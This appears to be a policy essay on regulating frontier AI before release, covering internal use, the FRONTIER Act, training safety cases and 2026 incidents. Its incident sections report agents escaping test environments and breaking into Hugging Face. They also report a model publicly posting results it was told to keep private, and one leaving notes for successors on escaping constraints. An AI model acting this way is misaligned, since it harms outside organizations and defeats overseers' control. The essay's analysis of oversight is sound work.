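All three of those tasks bear on internal use. Independent evaluators could check the summaries, better incident reports would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, and fully automated research would happen inside companies before it appeared in any product. On the evidence available, SB 53's internal-use provisions have so far been better at building trust than at enabling verification, since the regular description of the risks that officials receive is written by the company taking them.

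### Disclosing AI's part in building AI

Some newer proposals attach the duty to one kind of internal use. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had asked the Senate for more scrutiny before internal deployment, proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

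This approach suits Model B well. Its developer could not avoid the duty by calling the work research, because it would have to disclose research on new models. Officials would not need to determine when testing became use if the duty applied to each successor and required the developer to report what part AI had played in building it. Other internal uses would need a separate rule, because a model that analyzes millions of users' private messages, for example, could have serious effects without helping to build another model.

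The developer would also need a way to measure AI's role. It could use the share of code that AI generates, which companies can estimate, as Dario Amodei did when he put it at about 90 percent for Anthropic. But a model that chooses the experiments may matter more than one that writes far more code under close direction.

California may adopt a more concrete measure. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from state officials and outside experts, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) summarizes. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This figure is easier to check than a description because an auditor can measure a data center's total computation. But the company has to sort that total by purpose, and an overnight run that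 tests Model B on real experiments could be classified either way.

The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for critical incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the government limit the use of AI to design AI. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes this last measure as a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Model B might stay outside such a cap as long as a person approved each step, even if the approvals became a formality. The disclosure duty would apply to Model B much earlier, which is a good reason to have both the duty and the cap.

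UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not yet law and need the legislature's approval. Congress could still override the state. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would displace certain state laws, such as California's. The bill would also bar federal agencies from suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" except through the bill's own court procedure. That procedure would give the federal government a way to stop dangerous internal use, but California would lose one of its few routine ways to learn about such use if the bill replaced SB 53's summaries without an equivalent.

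## Duties attached to the company or to repeated checkpoints

Nobody can name the day Model B starts being used, but a law can avoid relying on that date by attaching duties to the developer. Once a company's spending or revenue passes a threshold, these duties apply continuously and cover whatever it is doing at the time. A law can also require the developer to justify going ahead at each of several set points during training.

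### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI statutes cover large AI developers. They offer this as an alternative to both sides of a long dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. The trigger would be the company's size, most naturally measured by its spending on AI research.

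Duties can be placed on the company because some risks do not belong to any single model. A developer keeps the weights of several models on the same network, so one theft could take them all. The same managers decide how far to trust each checkpoint. A duty on the company covers these risks without anyone having to decide which version counts as a new model, or when testing a model became using it. Company spending also appears in accounts that auditors already check, and it is a more reliable measure of a developer's size than training compute when methods change. For example, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had not become a smaller developer.

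Company-based duties also have weak points. A new company can train a dangerous model before its finances reach the threshold. A corporate group can spread its research over several companies, each below the threshold. And a rule covering everything a large firm does would burden many harmless activities, such as spam filtering, for no benefit.

State law already bases its heavier duties on company thresholds, such as revenue in California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as one emerging framework of published safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. SB 315 also requires annual audits from 2028, whether the company is planning, training or selling a model.

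Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported all three laws. He wants mandatory national rules for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Such rules would exempt OpenAI's smaller competitors, so the position is less self-serving than it might look.

### The FRONTIER Act's lines

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) defines three tiers of frontier developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. A *large* one has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. For a *very large* one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

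| Triggering event | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the lower line, with 90 days' grace | Large developers | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Passing the higher line, with 90 days' grace | Very large developers | Retain a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |
| Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Large developers | Send the government a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use |
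| Deploying a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Publish a transparency report |
| Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | All frontier developers | Report it within 72 hours |
| An emergency order from the commerce secretary | The developer named in it | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use |

Market entry triggers only the transparency report. The annual and periodic duties apply to the company itself, and the duties in the last two rows apply only if something goes wrong.

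The bill closes some gaps in California's law. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model in-house at all, not just whether to use it extensively. The bill also counts loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the duty to report would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

The verifier also helps the bill partly address models that change a little every week. If the verifier concludes that new capabilities or changes to a model have invalidated its last favorable finding, it must send the government a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. It doesn't have to wait for the developer to call a change material, but it has to notice the change itself and can judge only from what it has asked to see.

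The consequences of a bad report are less clear. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations in a regular report, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether this is adequate. The text leaves later regulations to determine when corrective action becomes mandatory. An emergency order would be binding immediately, with fines of up to $10 million a day, but it requires a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the secretary renews it based on a new finding.

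ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. The FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting this objection, since its verifiers would measure developers against an external standard, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the standard is loose, because an optimistic forecast of medical discoveries could outweigh almost any risk.

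### Newcomers, corporate groups and harmless work

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as a large developer, so a new company can release a model before it qualifies. Suppose the bill has been law for years when a new laboratory raises $3 billion. It spends $100 million a month, earns nothing, and trains a model above 10^26 operations in its first year. It releases the model at the start of month 13, and its revenue passes $50 million during month 15. The bill measures a company's size on the first day of each month, so the laboratory becomes a large developer in month 16. Its framework is due 90 days later, about six months after release.

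For this company, the size threshold works as a late market-entry trigger. If the bill had used "or", the company would have qualified in month 11, after spending its first billion, and its framework would have been due five months earlier. The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill does use "or".

Corporate groups should be easier, because the bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates. But its definition of an affiliate covers only companies that control one another, or are under common control, "through an intermediary", which leaves out direct control. Read literally, a parent company is a laboratory's affiliate if it owns the laboratory through a holding company, but not if it owns it directly. A court would probably reject that reading, and Congress could fix the definition with a few words.

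The FRONTIER Act limits most duties to frontier models and catastrophic risk, so they don't reach harmless work such as a large firm's spam filter. This means the bill still relies on a compute threshold. A company's size matters only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, and the framework applies only to such models. The bill therefore mixes company-level and model-level law, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's thesis suggests purely company-level law. Officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them.

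### Which state laws it would displace

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws.

This roughly separates building models from using them, but the boundary is not exact. Some state duties on building might survive, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which SB 1047 would have imposed, because it does not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reports. Developers would answer that the bill has a wider purpose, since it lets states regulate use only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training or release. Some state law on use would be preempted,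 because the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a model for its own internal use. Model B's owner therefore counts as a developer even while it is the model's only user. California's requirement for summaries of risk from internal use would probably be preempted, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal summaries.

The word "new" could also cause trouble, because SB 53 was in force before the bill existed. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office makes the intention clear by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsors the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

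A more practical problem is that the federal framework and audit duties begin a year after enactment, while the text sets no delay for pre-emption. During that year, a large developer might have no legal duty to publish a framework.

In June the same two sponsors had circulated a much longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace the three state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but does not expire.

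According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan had recorded no further action by early September. Like the other bills of this Congress, it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

### Justifying each stretch of training

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and traces its use to safety-critical industries. Whoever writes a safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

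For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company while it learns. This could rest on claims that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that someone would stop the run in time. Attempts to break out could provide evidence for the first of these. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems. If an attempt succeeds, a reader can see which claim has failed and what else depended on it, which a list of completed tests would not show.

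The definition by Feakins and colleagues concerns deployment. OpenAI applied the idea to development after its models escaped that summer. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody has seen before, whereas aircraft engineers can draw on knowledge of past failures.

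Under this approach, the duty applies each time a developer wants to continue training. A developer that passed a checkpoint in March could fail one in May and have to stop after spending most of the money. That is unpleasant for the company, but repeated checks can use what the developer learns during the run, which a plan written before training can't do.

### Who judges, how often, and with what consequence

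Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company itself decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, the training team must reply to a dissenting report by another member of staff, who looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

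This is better than approval by the manager who wants the model, but everyone with a veto works for the company that needs the run to succeed. OpenAI's November 18 post says its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review such decisions, but doesn't specify when review is required.

The published accounts of the guidelines give no fixed interval between reviews. The company needs a case before it starts or continues a run, but a run can last for months, and "continue" might refer to a restart, a new phase or every saved snapshot. A law would have to specify when reviews are due. If it required one at each doubling of computation from 10^25 FLOP, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach them after about 3, 6, 12, 23 and 46 days. The reviews would be closest together while the model was weakest, and the last two would be more than three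 weeks apart. Reviews every two weeks would avoid that, but a slower developer would then face more of them for the same model.

Capability is another way to space them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They favor perplexity as the basis, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

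*P* = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The developer can calculate this throughout training, which makes it convenient for setting checkpoints.

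It is a poor measure for comparing companies, though. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

More frequent reviews help only if they produce new evidence. Four independent reviews, each with a 50 percent chance of catching a dangerous tendency, would all miss it about 6 percent of the time. If all four used the same test and the model had learned to recognize it, the chance of a miss could stay at 50 percent. OpenAI appears to have this problem in mind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends tracking whether models recognize tests and setting limits that block a run if exceeded.

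The guidelines provide for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and for a plan to pause all related runs when a new flaw undermines the safety case. These measures are sensible and fairly severe, but OpenAI imposes them on itself and can relax them. Its December proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. The blogger thezvi seems right to doubt, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the safety-case plan would be enough, and also right that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented.

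A statute could supply the missing parts without creating a license. It could require the developer to file each safety case with an agency and let an outside verifier read it, and it could prohibit continuing a run without a safety case. Officials would need the power to object only in extreme cases. *Certified Safe* would go further, since its regulator must approve the run before it starts.

### Continuous promises without legal force

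On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are company-level duties in form, since they don't depend on a training run or a release. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promise by dismissing its auditor without breaking the law.

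The accord still seems to have had some effect. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI says this meets its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also notes that it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

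Apollo's part shows how much access a voluntary arrangement can give, and its limits. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developer, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has no obligation to invite anyone back after the four months.

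Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Lawfare describes a stronger version that the executive branch has been considering, a self-regulatory organization that every frontier developer would have to join. Its rules would legally bind members, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such an organization could make safety cases a legal duty and revise the details as methods changed, without a new statute each time. Critics worry that the industry would capture it, which is a reasonable fear when a few companies have most of the expertise.

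### Models B and D under each design

If a company as large as OpenAI owns Model B, the FRONTIER Act would cover most of the model's two years in-house. The company would have to explain how it decided to use the model, summarize the risks every three months, and let a licensed verifier examine them. The definition of a covered model requires use "in interstate or foreign commerce". The company might argue that research use doesn't qualify, but that would be hard to defend if the research contributed to products sold across the country.

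An independent laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell would never reach $50 million in revenue, so it would owe incident reports and little else. The commerce secretary could suspend its use of Model B in an emergency, but only if someone told the secretary that the model existed. If the $1 billion spending threshold applied on its own, the laboratory would owe a large developer's duties, including the summaries of risk from internal use. With only $3 billion to spend, it would still never reach the $10 billion threshold for a licensed verifier.

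OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases would apply whenever the developer trained Model B further by reinforcement learning, which for an in-house model might be every week. The guidelines cover training, not deployment, so they would not apply to the model's ordinary work. OpenAI's November procedure adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, but Model B then stays in internal use for two years while its tasks and permissions grow. A law could require a new safety case each time the model gained access to another sensitive system. It could also require the safety case for each successor's training run to describe what Model B had contributed, so that a flaw in one model would prompt questions about the next.

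Model D is harder for both designs to cover. Distillation is cheap, so its developer may spend $20 million and stay far below any company-level threshold. If the developer is very large, a pure company-level rule would cover Model D along with everything else the firm does, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The one exception is that an emergency order against a model also extends to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, whatever their size. But the order binds only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind a competitor that had quietly bought the outputs.

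A checkpoint would apply to Model D only if the rule counted its training as a frontier run. A definition based on compute would leave it out. One based on perplexity might too, since Model D gets much of its ability from long computation at the time of use, and Pachocki says perplexity can't detect that kind of gain. Tests of what the model can do when given hours to compute would work better, but a small developer that believes it is far from the frontier has no reason to run them.

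## The argument for duties before release, premise by premise

The case for legal duties that begin before release has four premises. First, a model can seriously harm people outside the company before its release. Second, a duty triggered by release does not yet bind the company when that harm occurs. Third, an earlier duty could do some good, even though nobody yet knows what the model can do. Fourth, that good would outweigh the burdens the duty imposes. Someone who accepts that unreleased models are dangerous can still reject the argument, for example by holding that no early duty would make much difference.

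### Harm before release

Stix and colleagues described the danger in April 2025, when there was little public evidence to test it against. They expected companies to use the most advanced systems in-house first, possibly with different safeguards and permissions from those customers would get. They focused on two scenarios. In one, a company automates its AI research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The model gains access to more and more resources without anyone noticing, and the company loses control of it. In the other, automated research speeds up progress so much that a company quietly gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

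They acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies used such systems with little scrutiny. They addressed their recommendations to companies, not legislators. The recommendations included tests for scheming before internal use, rules on which staff get access, and emergency plans made with governments.

The evidence is now much better, and most of it concerns computer break-ins. Four incidents from 2026 have fairly detailed public accounts, based on the developers' disclosures, allegations in a lawsuit and, for the July break-in, reports by the victim and an outside evaluator.

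| Date | Stage | Model and release status | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Evaluation | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Models broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests | Three organizations |
| By mid-May | Internal use | Unreleased OpenAI model | The model publicly posted benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private | OpenAI |
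| July 9–13 | Evaluation | Unreleased OpenAI research model, along with versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails | Agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, including five customer datasets |
| September 20 | Training | Unnamed internal OpenAI research model | An agent left its training environment and used an outside chatbot | The chatbot's operator |

Hugging Face suffered the most serious attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, and the agents were active in its systems for roughly two and a half days. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in an August investigation that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to their test, while METR thinks they mainly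 wanted to understand how it was scored. Hugging Face was a bystander in either case, and in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the break-in to a plane on a test flight falling on people "who weren't even passengers".

International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reported on July 31 that an Anthropic model had also breached a system during safety testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) puts the total at three organizations, in tests dating back to April. It describes only one of the three models involved as internal, which suggests that a developer's tests can endanger outsiders both before and after a model's release.

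The public posting is the weakest example because it mainly affected OpenAI, and because a model working on a benchmark may be in testing rather than in use.

More incidents than these four have been reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several of these government sites. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure shows how much the companies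 have to check, but not how many of the incidents hurt anyone.

None of the incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, let alone caused mass casualties. Bonta had every reason to mention any casualties in his complaint, but published accounts of it describe only break-ins and misuse of computer systems. The most worrying allegation is that agents gained access to government databases containing sensitive health information, but it does not include harm to patients. Hugging Face reported no impact on its other customer-facing models and datasets.

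The record also differs from what Stix and colleagues feared. The two sets of break-ins happened during evaluation, whereas both of their scenarios begin with internal use. The attackers of Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, not to take over a company's research. The closest match is a Reuters report, quoted by Transformer, that an OpenAI model used in-house left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Transformer also reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. So companies increasingly use models to build models, but nobody has shown that a model has sabotaged a successor or that a company has secretly gained political power this way.

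The premise therefore holds for serious but limited harm. For the catastrophes that worry many supporters of earlier duties, the evidence is indirect.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and notes that debunkers usually blame such episodes on poor programming or bad security. This is a good reason to doubt claims that models have desires, but it does not weaken the case for earlier duties. If bad security let the agents out, a legal duty to have good security is an obvious remedy, and Hugging Face's loss is the same whether or not the agents wanted anything. The essay also accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

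### Whether existing law fills the gap

A duty triggered by release does not bind a company before release, but other laws may. Herbosch notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office. In the United States, a defender of current law could argue that a statute about unreleased models is unnecessary because hacking is already a crime and people can sue for negligence.

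California is now testing part of that reply. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state sued on November 16, claiming that OpenAI's conduct created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI had released the models. OpenAI responded that it had investigated the problem openly, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If California wins, it will show that existing law can apply to what a developer does during testing.

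Computer-crime law fits less well because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into a computer. An engineer who sets up a test badly usually doesn't intend a break-in. A negligence claim doesn't require that intent, but the victim has to know who caused the loss and prove that carelessness led to it.

A simple formula shows when the threat of paying damages is enough. Suppose an accident does harm *H*, the company can pay at most *W*, and there is a probability *q* that the victim traces the harm to the company and wins. Leaving aside its reputation, the company should expect to pay

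*q* × min(*H*, *W*)

A developer has a strong enough reason to be careful if *q* is close to one and *W* is larger than *H*. OpenAI could afford to compensate Hugging Face, so *W* is large enough in that case, but the condition on *q* is harder to meet. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, but many victims would be less able to detect one. According to California's figures, the public had learned of only about a third of the incidents.

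For a catastrophe, *W* becomes a problem too. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for catastrophic harm. It concludes that the law must apply before harm occurs, through licensing, independent tests and a power to stop dangerous activity. The premise doesn't require all of this, since a duty to secure a model also applies before harm occurs and needs no license.

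The California suit also shows that old law can be unpredictable. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, the break-in alone would cost OpenAI $88 million. An injunction could matter more than either sum because it could require safer testing, but it would bind only OpenAI.

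Investigators also need information. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with already-public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents only in general terms. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. An investigation could establish what went wrong at several companies, which one lawsuit probably can't.

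In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object more broadly to governing AI through laws written for other purposes. They compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. Their main example is the Commerce Department's June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's newest models, which it imposed through export controls and lifted after informal negotiations. Public nuisance is a similar shortcut, which may work once but doesn't establish how well the next developer must isolate a test.

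Existing law therefore applies before release, which makes the second premise weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. But it mostly applies after an accident, and only if someone finds out. Legislators can also keep existing law and add new duties. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes duties that begin before release. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would also keep civil liability. A developer that followed every rule could then still owe damages for carelessness.

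### Duties that don't need a finished model

The objection that nobody can test a model before it exists applies to only some of the duties a law might impose.

| Duty | Does it need a finished model? | When it could usefully begin |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | No | When the company commits the computing power |
| Security for model weights | No | Before training |
| Shutdown controls | No | Before training |
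| Containment of training and tests | No, though a forecast helps decide how strict to be | Before the model can use tools or a network |
| Incident reports | No | As soon as training starts |
| Capability tests | Yes, or at least a snapshot | During training |
| Proof that safeguards prevent misuse | Yes | Before internal use, then again before release |

Security requirements have support well beyond people who worry about runaway models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. Such a law would apply during development, for a reason unrelated to what the next model can do.

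Amodei's proposals mix both kinds of duty. He would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using the model in-house and when it releases it. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for commercially released models, so this extends its position to earlier stages. At the start of training, the assessment can only be a forecast plus an account of security and containment. He would also let authorities stop training, internal use or release if tests found an unacceptable risk, which they could do only once there was a model, or at least a snapshot of one, to test.

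His proposed waiting period is harder to classify. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The company needs a finished model but doesn't need to understand it yet, because the wait is meant to give researchers time to study it. Someone would still have to measure whether the model was capable enough for the rule to apply. The delay would take up 8 to 12 percent of Model B's two years in-house.

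Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training ends, it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research to make the next generation more capable. Staff can use the model for security and safety research during that time if Anthropic has established that the model is safe to use in-house. Two weeks may be too short, given that Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior emerged only during about six weeks of internal use.

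Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would go further and let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He estimates from METR data that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index. His rule would make a market-entry trigger work for Model B, because the company would have to release the model and meet every duty that applies at release before using it for research. But it would also give companies a reason to release a dangerous model sooner. A model that is very good at hacking could do less damage if the company kept it in a secure building than if it sold it to thousands of strangers.

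### Would an earlier duty have changed the outcome?

A containment duty would plausibly have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, or at least shortened it. Afterwards, OpenAI isolated its test environments better, restricted internet access, tightened its controls on weights and increased monitoring. It could have taken all these measures before it knew how capable the research model was.

A duty to run capability tests would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running such a test when it happened. More testing requirements could have added to the danger. A law that requires a company to test how well its models can attack computers should also require it to run those tests somewhere safe.

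A legal duty might still have failed. OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated, so it could have certified this to a regulator in good faith. In September, an agent escaped from a training environment even after the company had strengthened its security. So a written plan is probably not enough, and an outside team would have to try to break out of the environment before the test begins.

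Misconfiguration caused the break-ins at the three organizations in Anthropic's case. A second person, if legally required to check the settings and review unexpected outside connections, could have caught it, but any large company will sometimes make mistakes. The time between April and the disclosure on July 30 matters more. If Anthropic had found and reported the earliest break-in promptly, it might have avoided the later ones. OpenAI and other developers would also have had a warning before July.

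Prompt reporting would not have stopped OpenAI's model from posting the results, but officials could have learned of it sooner. OpenAI disclosed the episode at least ten weeks later. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, OpenAI would have had to report it by late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack began, if the definition of an incident had covered it.

Officials probably wouldn't have used that time well. Transformer reports that one AI science advisor reviews developers' risk summaries in California, and that the state can't force a company to act on them. OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw the model, but it did so until it had better safeguards, then returned it to internal use. This is evidence that companies sometimes do the right thing even when it sets back their own research, and that a report to officials who couldn't force a company to act would have added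 little.

The September episode is the clearest case for an early duty. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behavior within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. A law requiring an automatic stop after such an alert would have prevented most of those two hours, and a developer can build that control without knowing anything about the model's abilities. The benefit would have been small here because the agent had only reached a chatbot, but it would be large if a model were attacking a hospital or copying its own weights.

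Early duties on containment, reporting and shutdown would therefore have had a reasonable chance of helping in three of the four cases. For the break-ins, a duty that began when the models first gained access to tools or a network would have come soon enough, provided it had no exemption for tests. These incidents don't show that the law should begin when a company plans a training run. The best reasons for starting before models have that access are still theft and the time it takes to build shutdown controls.

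### What early duties cost

The most visible drawback is delay. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mynavi News adds that smaller research projects continued, and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

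A six-week delay would waste roughly $100 million of computation if the company left its chips idle. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would perform about 1.45 × 10^26 operations in that time, and Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate is $70 million for 10^26 operations. The company could avoid this waste by using the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. However, the estimate leaves out revenue from the later model and any ground lost to competitors, which could be worth far more than the computation.

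Anthropic chose the delay, and a company that can end a pause when it likes bears less risk than one that needs an official's permission. Anthropic made a similar choice when it paused some training and evaluations, as International Business Times reported in *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). These examples show that a leading developer can survive a short interruption, but not that a new laboratory with money for only one large run could.

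An abandoned run is the worst case for such a laboratory. If an authority stopped training three-quarters of the way through, the laboratory might have nothing to sell and no money left. Notices and security rules carry little of this risk, because the developer can comply with them without jeopardizing the run. A power to stop training is much riskier, which is a good reason to reserve it for cases where tests have found something alarming.

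Companies may also produce paperwork that nobody learns from, as already happens to some extent. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, tells Transformer that existing state laws make companies publish more about their safety practices without requiring those practices to meet any minimum standard. Starting the same duty earlier would produce more documents of the same quality. It would be better to require fewer documents and specify what goes in them. *Scaling Securely*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a single reporting standard for internal use that would serve California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice, so companies wouldn't have to write three versions.

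The harm from slowing research depends on which research the duty slows. A containment rule could delay a safety team that needs to test a model without refusals just as much as a product team. Anthropic's waiting period avoids some of this delay by exempting safety work, but the exemption could tempt a company to describe ordinary research as safety research. International competition is another concern. Amodei supports slowing down but rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

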